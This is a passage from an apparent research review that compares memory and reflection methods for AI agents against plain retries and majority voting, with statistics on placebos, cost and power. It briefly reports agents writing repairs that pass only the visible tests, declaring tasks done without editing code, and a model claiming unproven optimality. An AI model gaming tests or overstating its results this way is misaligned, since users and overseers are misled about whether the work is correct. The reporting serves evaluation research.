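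The placebo in *VibeMemBench* was a short passage about dumplings, the weather and a cat asleep on a sofa. It lowered the success rates of three models by 0.7 to 3.4 points, though chance could explain all three differences. It also shortened GLM-5's attempts from 77 steps to 69, which was most of the reduction seen with the real lesson. Without this control, readers would probably have credited the real lesson with the whole reduction.

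The irrelevant passage appeared to help on tasks with room for improvement. Each model had attempted every task four times without memory. With the passage, each model had a net gain of 6 to 10 successes on the tasks it had failed at least once, and a net loss of 9 to 22 on the tasks it had solved all four times. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because the models had been unlucky on some tasks in the earlier attempts and lucky on others. With the real lessons, the same three models gained 25 to 31 successes on the previously failed tasks. The fair estimate of the lessons' benefit is that gain minus the gain from the irrelevant passage.

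The placebo in *VibeMemBench* differed in length from the real lesson, so it could not fully control for the effect of a longer prompt. A shared upper limit does not guarantee equal length. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), two control versions of the memory were both limited to 2,048 tokens, but one averaged 2,004 tokens and the other about 1,500. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) avoids this in one of its tests by padding every version to the same number of tokens.

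A model may easily ignore an irrelevant placebo, such as text about a sleeping cat, so a stricter placebo should resemble a real memory. *MemDelta* recommends using notes picked at random from the same memory store. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* also tests each memory on tasks whose answers it doesn't contain. Memories helped in 36.0% of cases when they contained the answer, and in 6.8% of cases on comparable tasks when they did not.

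Yu and colleagues also tested a version of Recuris with all its memory software but nothing learned. On a set of customer-service tasks, the software alone had no clear effect. Its scores differed from the plain agent's by −0.6 to +5.2 points across four models, and every interval included zero.

### Telling an effect from noise

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested a coding agent that used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model. When the conversation grew too long, the harness shortened it and restored the latest finding from a helper agent that had explored the code. This memory works within a single attempt, so the experiment can't show whether lessons from one attempt help the next, but it does show how much noise such a comparison has to overcome.

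Renor first checked whether the tasks were solvable. The known correct repair passed the tests on only 37 of the 129 tasks, and on 105 after Renor fixed the software environment. If even the correct repair fails a task's tests, the task counts as a failure both for agents that remember earlier attempts and for agents that simply try again, which makes any real difference between them harder to see.

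On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with memory and 25 without, a gain of four tasks, or 8.3 percentage points. In a second run without memory, it solved 28, three more than in the first. Nine tasks changed outcome between the two runs without memory, compared with six between the first of those runs and the run with memory. In its second run without memory, the agent also solved all five tasks that it had previously solved only with memory.

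Renor then tested 50 new tasks, and the estimate reversed. The agent solved 18 with memory and 23 without. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with memory and 48 without. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of memory ran from −8.3 to +6.3 percentage points, so the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Renor used a paired test, in which both versions of the agent attempt the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which version is better. There were six of these among the first 48 tasks, and the version with memory solved five of them. McNemar's test treats each of the six as a fair coin toss, so if memory made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time.

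The smallest effect the experiment can detect also depends on the share of tasks that change outcome. If the two versions get different outcomes on a share d of n tasks, the standard error of the difference in success rates is roughly √(d/n). Nine changes in 48 tasks give a standard error of 6.3 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 18 points. If the same share of tasks changed outcome, detecting a five-point effect would take about 590 tasks. If the two versions attempted different tasks and each succeeded about half the time, it would take about 1,570 tasks per version.

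Running several attempts per task also reduces the noise, but it can't replace a larger set of tasks, because attempts at the same task share its peculiarities. *VibeMemBench* uses four attempts at each of its 111 tasks and calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks. The useful lessons raised success rates by up to 4.5 points, but the intervals for all five models included zero. Many tasks may also contribute little information. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, 84.8% of the 1,157 pairings of a memory with a task showed no difference. Experimenters can look for tasks that the agent solves only sometimes, but they should choose them using separate runs, or chance will produce apparent gains, as it did for the placebo.

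Testing many methods also creates false positives. If 20 memory systems have no effect, on average one will still pass a test at the 5% level. Mirzaei made 36 comparisons, and 15 of the differences were significant before correction. Ten remained significant after correcting for the number of methods within each combination of model and problem set, and two after correcting for all 36 comparisons.

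### Solving a task within a budget and solving it reliably

Even a large experiment can give different answers depending on the measure of success. If memory raises the success rate per attempt from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points, then pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, rises only from 97% to almost 100%. If memory raises the success rate from 2% to 10%, a gain of 8 points, pass@4 rises from 8% to 34%. Pass@4 matters to a user who can make four attempts and check the results, while success per attempt matters to someone who has to rely on a single attempt.

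Yu and colleagues tested Recuris on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. After each failure, a second model wrote a lesson for the next attempt at the same task. The agent solved 53 tasks within four attempts, 26.4 points more than the 30 that the plain agent solved with one. But an agent whose starting memory was left unchanged also gained 26.4 points from extra attempts, going from 28 tasks with one attempt to 51 with four. With four attempts each, the learning agent therefore solved only two more tasks, a gain of 2.3 points. It solved seven that the agent with unchanged memory missed, and missed five that the other solved. Two identically configured sets of runs with the starting memory differed by 5.7 points, more than twice that gain.

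Yu and colleagues then ran four full attempts at each task with the starting memory and four with the learned one, even when an earlier attempt had succeeded.

| Measure | Starting memory | Learned memory | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, 56 tasks with a learned skill | 17.4% | 21.9% | +4.5 (−0.9 to +9.8) |
| Pass@4, same 56 tasks | 39.3% | 42.9% | +3.6 (−8.9 to +16.1) |
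| Success per attempt, all 87 tasks | 46.1% | 48.9% | +2.9 (−0.6 to +6.3) |
| Pass@4, all 87 tasks | 60.9% | 63.2% | +2.3 (−5.7 to +10.3) |

All four estimates favour the learned memory, but their intervals all include zero. Because the estimates come from overlapping data, their agreement adds little evidence. The intervals for success per attempt are less than half as wide as those for pass@4, so success per attempt is more likely to reveal a small effect. On one task that Yu and colleagues examined more closely, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with the learned memory and 7 of 16 with the starting memory. This is good evidence of a benefit on that task, but little evidence about the average benefit across tasks.

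Success per attempt does not account for the work needed to create the memory. The agent had to fail at least once, and another model had to study the failure. A user who needs a task solved only once can stop at the first success, so the relevant measure is success within four attempts, where Recuris had no clear advantage over retrying. A user who repeats the task every day could benefit from even a small rise in reliability.

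### A short checklist

- Decide which resource is scarce, match it, and report the others.
- Count every model call, including those that write, search or check the memory, and include failed attempts to build one.
- Give both agents the same feedback, the same rule for choosing an answer and the same number of candidates.
- Convert the cost of a reusable memory into extra retries, and give them to the baseline.
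- Run all five versions on the same tasks, with a placebo of equal length. If the memory grows over a task stream, try several task orders.
- Calculate in advance how small an effect the test can detect.
- Check the logs to make sure that the memory reached the agent.
- Report success per attempt as well as pass@k, with intervals that treat each task as one unit.

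## Experiments in which agents retry the same task

Researchers were comparing elaborate agents with plain retries before 2026. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) called for stronger baselines and for comparisons that include cost. Bai and colleagues credit it with showing that repeated sampling can match elaborate agents on programming tasks. They also note that the paper introducing LATS, a method that combines reflections with tree search, reported similar WebShop scores for Reflexion and an agent that only retried.

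Three experiments from 2026 compare the methods more exactly by starting them all from the same failed attempts, so a lucky first attempt can't favour any of them. A fourth has no shared start but tests the same memory methods under several ways of searching for an answer.

### Three kinds of memory against plain retries

In VRL-Bench, Bai and colleagues gave agents up to six attempts at each of 640 MiniWoB exercises, ten of each of 64 types, and 100 WebShop purchases. Agents stopped retrying a task once they succeeded. Using three models, the study compared memoryless retries with Reflexion and with adapted versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet (DC-Cu\*) and ACE (ACE\*). DC-Cu\* rewrites its whole sheet of lessons after each failure, while ACE\* only adds entries to its playbook.

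| Tasks and model | Retry | Reflexion | DC-Cu\* | ACE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

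None of the three memory methods beat retrying in every case. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion solved 55% of the tasks and retrying solved 39%. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion solved 46% and retrying solved 50%.

Comparing Reflexion with only a single attempt would have overstated its benefit for both models. GPT-5.4 nano made 28% of the purchases correctly on its first attempt. Reflexion would have appeared to add 27 percentage points, but plain retries account for 11 of them. GLM-4.7-FlashX started at 33%, and Reflexion would have appeared to add 13 points, although the agent did better when it retried without Reflexion.

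In 12 of the 18 comparisons between using a memory and retrying, the difference cannot be distinguished from noise because its 95% interval includes zero. Of the other six, memory did better than retrying in four and worse in two.

| Method, tasks and model | Difference from retry in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Reflexion, WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| ACE\*, WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +14 (+7 to +22) |
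| ACE\*, WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | +11 (+2 to +20) |
| ACE\*, MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +2.0 (+0.2 to +4.4) |
| DC-Cu\*, MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | −3.3 (−6.3 to −0.3) |
| DC-Cu\*, WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | −11 (−19 to −3) |

Reflexion's four-point loss with GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop is not statistically significant, since its interval runs from −12 to +4. Bai and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Applying Holm's correction, a standard method, to their reported p-values leaves only the first two gains in the table significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that memory sometimes beats retrying than that it sometimes does worse. The intervals account for variation from the choice of tasks, but not from running the same models again.

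### Longer attempts and more tokens

Bai and colleagues gave each method the same limits on attempts and steps but not on tokens. Their appendix reports that GPT-5.4 nano used an average of 21,703 tokens per WebShop task, counting all attempts, with plain retries and 78,506 with Reflexion, or 3.6 times as many. Across the three models, the memory methods used 2.1 to 4.2 times as many tokens as plain retries on WebShop and 1.2 to 2.3 times as many on MiniWoB.

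With the extra tokens, the GPT-5.4 nano agent without memory could have made about 18 more attempts at each of the 61 purchases it had failed, assuming each attempt used its average number of tokens. To match Reflexion, it would have needed to complete 16 of those purchases. It had completed 11 of 72 in its first five retries, but the remaining ones were probably harder, so it is hard to guess which agent would do better with equal token budgets.

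Attempts were also longer with Reflexion. On WebShop, where each attempt could take up to 15 steps, GPT-5.4 nano took about 3.6 steps per attempt when retrying and 6.2 with Reflexion, based on the reported averages. Some of the gain may have come from looking at more products before buying, which an instruction to search longer might also achieve. But GLM-4.7-FlashX also took more steps with Reflexion (7.6, up from 5.5) and bought the right product less often, so longer attempts weren't enough by themselves.

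### Reflections that help early and then stop helping

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw its reflections. An agent using GPT-4o-mini had up to six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and up to five at each of 100 HotPotQA questions. In three conditions, the model wrote a reflection after every failure, but the harness had a fixed probability of withholding all stored reflections from the next attempt.

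| Chance of withholding the reflections | ALFWorld | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 76.1% | 49% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 45% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 49% |
| 75% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 100% (plain retry) | 74.6% | 50% |

The final scores don't establish a best setting. On ALFWorld, the highest score was 6.7 points above plain retries, with an interval from −2.2 to +15.7. On HotPotQA, always showing the reflections scored one point below plain retries, with an interval from −5 to +3. Those retries recovered 14 of the 64 HotPotQA questions that the agent had failed at first, whereas the baselines in the original Reflexion experiment recovered none.

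On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections solved more tasks than the agent without them only in the early retries. All conditions shared a first attempt that solved 76 tasks and failed 58. Over the next two attempts, the agent with reflections solved 26 of the failed tasks and the agent without them solved 14. Over the last three attempts, the agent with reflections solved none of its remaining 32 tasks, while the agent without them solved 10 of its remaining 44. Success rates usually fall on later attempts because the harder tasks are left over, but that alone is unlikely to explain three attempts without a success.

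Bai and colleagues conclude that reflections draw the agent towards one account of what went wrong and away from alternatives. Yet in the conditions that sometimes withheld reflections, the agent repeated an entire failed sequence of actions less often when it saw them, in 10.9% of ALFWorld attempts compared with 37.6% when it didn't. None of the 304 exact repeats in the experiment succeeded, so a large share of the plain retries was wasted. An agent that retried with more randomness in its choices might have been a stronger baseline.

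Memory and retrying also helped on different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the retrying agent failed, and the retrying agent solved 13 that the agent with reflections failed. On HotPotQA, these numbers were 2 and 3. The best of the five conditions recovered 33 of the 58 ALFWorld failures, and all five together recovered 49. But the five together had five times as many retries, and Renor's repeated runs showed that identical runs of an agent also solve somewhat different tasks. Five runs of plain retries would have shown how much of the variety came from the reflections.

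### Planning the remaining attempts

Bai and colleagues used these results to design VEX², a memory method meant to keep alternatives open. After each failure, a model reads the task, the record of every failed attempt and the number of attempts left. It lists several strategies, divides the remaining attempts among them and writes instructions for the next attempt. The agent receives the whole response and restarts the task.

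In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a foundation. It chose the requested shade, MN4, but the purchase failed. VEX² assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin, two to checking the first product's options and none to repeating the purchase. The agent looked for the same shade in another product and succeeded on its second attempt. With Reflexion, the agent switched to another product but left out the shade, then went back and bought the original foundation four more times. In another task, the agent bought the same sea salt on all six attempts with Reflexion, while with VEX² it tried three products and succeeded on the fourth attempt. Bai and colleagues picked both cases to illustrate the difference between the methods, so the cases don't show how common it is.

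| Tasks and model | Retry | VEX² | Difference in points (95% interval) | Tokens relative to retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 93.9% | +6.6 (+2.2 to +12.0) | 2.6 times |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 87.0% | +4.5 (+0.5 to +9.4) | 4.1 times |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 84.1% | +1.6 (−1.1 to +4.4) | 3.8 times |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 61% | +16 (+9 to +23) | 2.4 times |
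| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 56% | +17 (+10 to +25) | 2.4 times |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 58% | +8 (−1 to +17) | 1.6 times |

VEX² scored higher than retrying in all six settings, although both intervals for the difference with GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. With the other two models on WebShop, it completed every purchase that retrying did. The gain came almost entirely from solving more tasks rather than from solving the same tasks in fewer attempts.

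With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, VEX² scored only one point higher than Reflexion, with an interval of −8 to +10 for the difference. But it used a third fewer tokens than Reflexion and took about 3.9 steps per attempt, close to the 3.6 of plain retries. Longer attempts therefore can't explain much of its gain over retrying. Its extra tokens might, since the same token budget would have allowed about ten more retries at each unsolved purchase. VEX² also differs from Reflexion in several ways, including the list of strategies and the count of remaining attempts, so it's unclear which of these matters.

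### Feedback that identifies the mistake

WebShop gives the agent little feedback on a failed purchase beyond a partial score, such as 0.67. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a case where feedback can be much more specific in *DecompGym*. They asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write programs for 81 planning problems, such as choosing where to open warehouses or how to cut stock material with little waste. Each program had to use a prescribed algorithm that breaks the problem into smaller ones. To succeed, it had to finish within 60 seconds, pass a set of numerical checks and come within 1% of the best possible result. The model GPT-6 Astra also read the code to check that it used the prescribed algorithm.

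The 12 models succeeded on 853 of their 972 first attempts. Cheng and colleagues then had the models retry each of the 119 failures in two ways, with up to ten attempts in all. In one, the model started again from the original task. In the other, it first wrote a diagnosis of the failed program, with access to the program's output and the judge's explanation, and then received both the program and the diagnosis for its next attempt.

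| Attempts allowed | Failures recovered by plain retries | Failures recovered with reflection | Lead of reflection | Lead without the optimality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 94 | 27 | 8 |
| 3 | 83 | 110 | 27 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 117 | 7 | 5 |

Reflection had a large lead over plain retries after two and three attempts, but by the tenth the plain retries had nearly caught up. Reflection had only nine failures left after three attempts, so its lead could hardly grow. On ALFWorld, by contrast, it got stuck with many tasks unsolved.

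The last column shows how much depends on the rule that a program may call its solution optimal only if it has proved that no better one exists. Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 attempts that the judge rejected for breaking this rule. On one task, its program found a way to cut the required pieces from 87 lengths of stock, the fewest possible. The judge rejected the claim that this was optimal because the program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated. With reflection, the model's second attempt returned the same result and added the missing proof, whereas without reflection the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts.

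Retrying is unlikely to fix this mistake, because the agent makes it nearly every time and can't tell that anything is wrong. If programs that broke only this rule count as successes, reflection's lead after three attempts falls from 27 to 10, and the whole drop comes from Claude Sonnet 5's results.

Reflection worked far less well when the feedback was vague. After the judge rejected a program's method, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a program's result was too far from the best one, the agent was told only that the result had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. The two kinds of failure also differ in difficulty, since correcting an unjustified claim of optimality may take a few lines, while improving a poor result may require a different algorithm.

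Cheng and colleagues report that 66% of retries succeeded with reflection and 39% without it. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the retries without reflection include many more late attempts at difficult tasks. The first retries covered the same 119 failures under both methods, and 79% succeeded with reflection and 56% without it. Agents using reflection also saw the failed program and the judge's explanation, while the other agents saw neither. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the old code, the outside feedback and the written diagnosis. Each model also made only one series of attempts per task and method.

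The models needed 176 retries in total with reflection, compared with 281 without it. However, of the eleven models whose token counts could be compared, all nine that ever needed a retry used more tokens with reflection. Claude Sonnet 5 used 27% more, although its average time per task fell from 121 to 108 seconds.

### A transcript, a lesson or only the news of failure

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated several things that a memory can contain. They had an agent using gpt-5.4-mini attempt to fix 75 real faults from 12 Python projects, six times each. For each of the 181 attempts that failed, they ran five separate retries, which started from the original code but received different information about the failed attempt.

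| What the retry received | Faults repaired | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | |
| A shortened transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) |
| A lesson the model had written from that transcript | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) |
| A list of failed tests, error messages and edited files | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) |
| The lesson and the list | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) |

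All four memories did better than the plain retry, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 20 points. After technical interruptions, Ye and colleagues analysed the first 46 tasks and found that the transcript added a statistically significant 18.6 points. That gain did not hold on the remaining 29 tasks, where retries with the transcript did 5.9 points worse than plain ones.

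A plain retry cost about 2.1 cents. The transcript added 0.4 cents, the lesson 0.9, and the lesson with the list 0.8. Dividing these costs by the success rates gives about 7.0 cents per repaired fault for plain retries, 6.4 for the transcript and 8.1 for the lesson. A repeat with the larger model gpt-5.4 gave the same order, at about 19, 18 and 23 cents. With both models, then, writing a lesson cost more per repaired fault than plain retries, though the success rates are too uncertain to settle the question. In the repeat, the success rate was 10.6 points higher with the transcript than with plain retries, and 7.1 points higher with the lesson, but with only 85 failures both intervals extended about 19 points on each side.

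The transcript seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from giving up. The agent finished without editing any source file in 30.9% of plain retries, sometimes because it declared the task done, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file that needed repair, success rates were close, at 44.3% without memory and 46.4% with the transcript. Ye and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results. They also allowed the agent only eight responses per attempt, and with a higher limit it might give up less often in plain retries.

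Every memory began with a notice that the previous attempt had failed, and this notice alone might have made the agent try harder. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran new retries in which some agents received only the notice. With gpt-5.4-mini, the notice alone raised the success rate by 3.2 points (interval −5.0 to +11.9), and adding the transcript raised it by another 12.2 points (+4.2 to +20.0). The transcript's effect was the only significant result among the 12 comparisons, and it comes from a run that stopped after 156 of the 181 failures. With gpt-5.4, agents that received only the notice did 7.1 points worse than plain retries, although chance could explain the difference.

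Seeing test results may also lead an agent to aim only to pass those tests. Ye and colleagues counted a fault as repaired when the tests that revealed it passed, and later ran each project's full set of tests on the successful repairs. Some repairs then failed tests that a correct version passes: 3 of 54 after plain retries, 3 of 67 with the lesson, 11 of 71 with the transcript, and 16 of 72 with the lesson and the list.

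Without these repairs, the transcript's lead over plain retries falls from 9.4 points to 5.0, and the lead of the lesson with the list falls from 9.9 to 2.8. The lesson without the list keeps its lead of 7.2 points. All the intervals include zero, and some of the additional failures were minor, such as not passing a project's check of its code formatting. Still, the ranking of the memories depends on how carefully someone checks the repairs.

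### Reflection with and without tree search

In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) did not tell the agent whether its final answers were correct. The agent could see the results of its own database queries and commands, so this differs from reflection without outside feedback. A second model scored the attempts, and a low score led to a reflection. The agent always made five attempts, and a task counted as solved if any of them was correct. Li and Tao call this best-of-N, although the measure is pass@5.

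They also tested reflections in a tree search, in which the agent considers several possible next steps, a model scores them, and the search continues from the most promising ones. The search requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, such as a database that the agent only reads.

| Tasks | Five attempts | Five attempts with reflection | Tree search | Tree search with reflection |
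|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL (database questions) | 49.0% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 60.8% |
| WikiTQ (database questions) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 44.9% |
| KGQA (questions about a knowledge graph) | 31.9% | 33.3% | 23.2% | 34.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 23.6% | 25.8% | not possible | not possible |

Reflection had the higher score in all seven comparisons, but the difference was significant in only two, both with tree search. In those two, reflection gained six questions and lost none on WikiSQL (p = 0.031), and gained ten and lost two on KGQA (p = 0.039). With five separate attempts, it gained five questions and lost two on WikiSQL, and gained five and lost four on KGQA.

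Li and Tao suggest that the scoring model in a tree search rejects steps that follow bad advice, whereas a separate attempt follows the advice to the end. One WikiSQL question shows how this could work. The answer was in a table called SWAT Games. After the first failure, the reflections contained correct advice to look for a table with columns for platform, year and developer, but the agent never opened SWAT Games in five separate attempts. In the tree search, one step proposed after the first reflection was to inspect that table. The scoring model rated this step highly, and the search then found the answer.

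The evidence that reflection works better in a tree search is weak. The test sets had only 49 to 89 tasks, and neither significant result remains significant after correction for the study's 23 comparisons. When compared directly, tree search with reflection and five attempts with reflection did not differ significantly on any of the three sets. On KGQA, reflection also had more room to improve the tree search, because without memory the tree search solved fewer questions than five plain attempts. With reflection, it solved only two more of the 69 questions than the plain attempts did.

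The largest effect in the study was in beam search, a simpler search that keeps the best few options at each step. The KGQA score rose from 7.2% to 27.5% when the model could see the alternatives it had already proposed. The explanation is similar, since the model often proposed the same step several times when it couldn't see them. Even then, beam search did not reach the 31.9% of five plain attempts.

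Li and Tao also tested a memory of facts, such as the names of the tables in a database. It made no significant difference to accuracy, but it shortened attempts by about 20% on the two sets of database questions and 26% on KGQA. On the database questions, the agent skipped listing the tables in 70% to 77% of its later attempts, compared with 4% to 5% without the memory. On WikiSQL, this reduced the average attempt from 6.1 steps to 4.9, saving about six steps over five attempts. However, extracting the facts took an extra call to a stronger model after each attempt, which offset most of the saving in model calls.

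The agent did worse with both the facts and reflections than with reflections alone. On WikiSQL, its score fell from 58.8% to 52.9%, and it skipped the listing step in only 20% of later attempts. In one case Li and Tao found, the reflection included a step-by-step plan that called for listing the tables, and the agent followed the plan even though it already had the list.

### Why the results differ

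Memory's advantage was clearest when the feedback identified a mistake that the agent would otherwise have repeated, as with the claims of optimality in DecompGym. But more specific feedback didn't always bring a larger gain. With GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion gained 16 points on WebShop from little more than partial scores. In the repair study, the list of failed tests and error messages had the smallest estimated benefit, perhaps because every attempt, including a plain retry, already began with the results of a test run on the faulty code.

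Memory's advantage also depends on the number of attempts. In DecompGym and on ALFWorld, memory gained most of its lead on the first one or two retries, so it is more attractive to someone who can make one more attempt than to someone who can make nine. Ye and colleagues tested only a single retry after each failure, so their estimates may be too high for longer series. But the lead can last longer, as on WebShop, where Reflexion was still 16 points ahead after six attempts.

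The result can reverse from one model to another, and model strength doesn't explain the difference. In DecompGym, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task on the first attempt, so memory could not help them. Among the weaker models, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of the 81 tasks within three attempts with reflection and 61 without, but GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with reflection and 76 without. In the repair study, the estimated gains were similar for the smaller and the larger model.

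GLM-4.7-FlashX did worse with Reflexion than with plain retries on both MiniWoB and WebShop. Bai and colleagues also ran GLM-5.1, a related model, on a separate set of MiniWoB tasks. It scored 90.5% with Reflexion and 89.1% with plain retries.

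## Experiments on reasoning problems without outside feedback

An agent retrying a purchase or a code repair gets outside feedback on each attempt, even if only a partial score, but a model working on a mathematics problem without an answer key gets none. The model can judge its earlier solution and write another, but the judgment comes from the same weights as the solution. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, self-criticism can't supply the missing knowledge.

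A model can also lower its score by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it solves 90 of 100 problems, then corrects 2 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 90 right ones. Its score falls to 89, even though it corrected a fifth of its errors and spoiled only one in thirty of its right answers. An outside check would prevent this loss, because the model would revise only the wrong answers.

An agent that simply retries also needs a way to choose among its answers when nobody can check them. The usual method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model solves the problem several times independently and the software submits the most common final answer. Voting works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

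### Early work on self-correction

Researchers doubted self-correction soon after Reflexion appeared. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their own answers. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. It rose to 97.5% when the experimenters used the correct answers to stop the loop at the first success. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) let models repair programs that had failed unit tests. Ten GPT-4 programs with one repair each had a pass rate about 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 independent programs. Two programs with ten repairs each did about 3% worse than 22 independent ones. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that majority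 voting usually matched or beat several more elaborate methods given the same budget. Reflexion beat voting only when it could use the correct answers. Without them, GPT-4 identified only 15.6% of its wrong GSM8K answers as wrong.

### How to compare reflection with voting at any cost

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from each problem set and reported no confidence intervals, so chance could explain many of the differences they found. Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 150 GSM8K problems and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, and no method had access to the correct answers.

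Two of the seven methods produce a single solution, either directly or after writing a plan. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its solution three times. Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong, while a forced version always retries three times. In self-selection, the model chooses among eight of its own solutions, and in debate, three copies of the model read and revise each other's solutions. The 7B model was tested with only four of the methods, so there are 36 comparisons in all.

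These methods rarely cost the same as a whole number of independent answers. Mirzaei therefore built a curve that gives the accuracy of voting at any cost:

1. The model solves each problem 16 times independently, and the software records the final answer and token count of every solution.
2. To simulate a vote among four answers, the software draws four of the 16 at random. It checks whether the most common answer is correct and adds up the tokens of those four solutions.
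3. It repeats the draw 200 times for each problem. The average accuracy and cost over all problems give one point on the curve.
4. It does the same for votes among 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 12 and 16 answers and joins the points with straight lines.
5. For each method under test, it looks up the accuracy of voting at that method's own average cost.

The same 16 solutions can be used for every vote size because any four drawn at random are four independent solutions. Running the model again for each size would take far more compute and estimate the same quantity.

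For example, Self-Refine with the 7B model generated an average of 2,627 tokens per competition problem and solved 66.7% of the problems. An independent solution took 536 tokens, so about 4.9 of them use as many tokens as Self-Refine. With that many tokens, voting has an estimated accuracy of 73.0% on the curve, 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine (interval 2.0 to 11.1). The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the straight lines between its points run slightly below it. They therefore underestimate voting's accuracy slightly, which favours the methods under test.

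### Rewriting and reflecting lose to voting

No method did reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten of them, the method did reliably worse, and in all ten it was Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or self-selection.

| Model and problems | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the cost of Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Voting at the cost of forced Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
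| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

The gap remained with larger models. At 7B, the two rewriting methods scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting, and all four differences were significant after correcting for the number of methods.

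Even without counting the extra tokens, these models gained nothing from reconsidering their answers. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine solved exactly as many problems as a single answer did, although it generated about five to six times as many tokens. Forced Reflexion never solved more than a single answer did.

Part of voting's lead comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off some long solutions before the final answer. A method that relies on one final response fails if that response is cut off, but voting can still succeed if some of its solutions finish. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the 109 competition problems for which every run of the 7B model had produced a readable answer. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Self-selection went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 ahead. These problems were easier than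 average, so it's not clear which analysis is closer to the truth.

### A reflection loop that never ran

With the smallest model, the standard version of Reflexion never wrote a reflection or tried again, because the model judged its first answer correct on all 300 problems. According to the reported scores, 120 of those answers were wrong. Reflexion's 74.0% on GSM8K was therefore the score of a single answer per problem. It looked efficient because its cost was low, and it beat voting at the same cost by 3.9 points, though chance could explain the difference.

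The 3B model retried on 23% of the GSM8K problems and 69% of the competition problems, so the same procedure was effectively a different experiment on each set. A study of reflection should therefore report how often the agent reflects. The wording of the question may also matter. Mirzaei used a single prompt throughout, which asked the model only whether its answer was correct.

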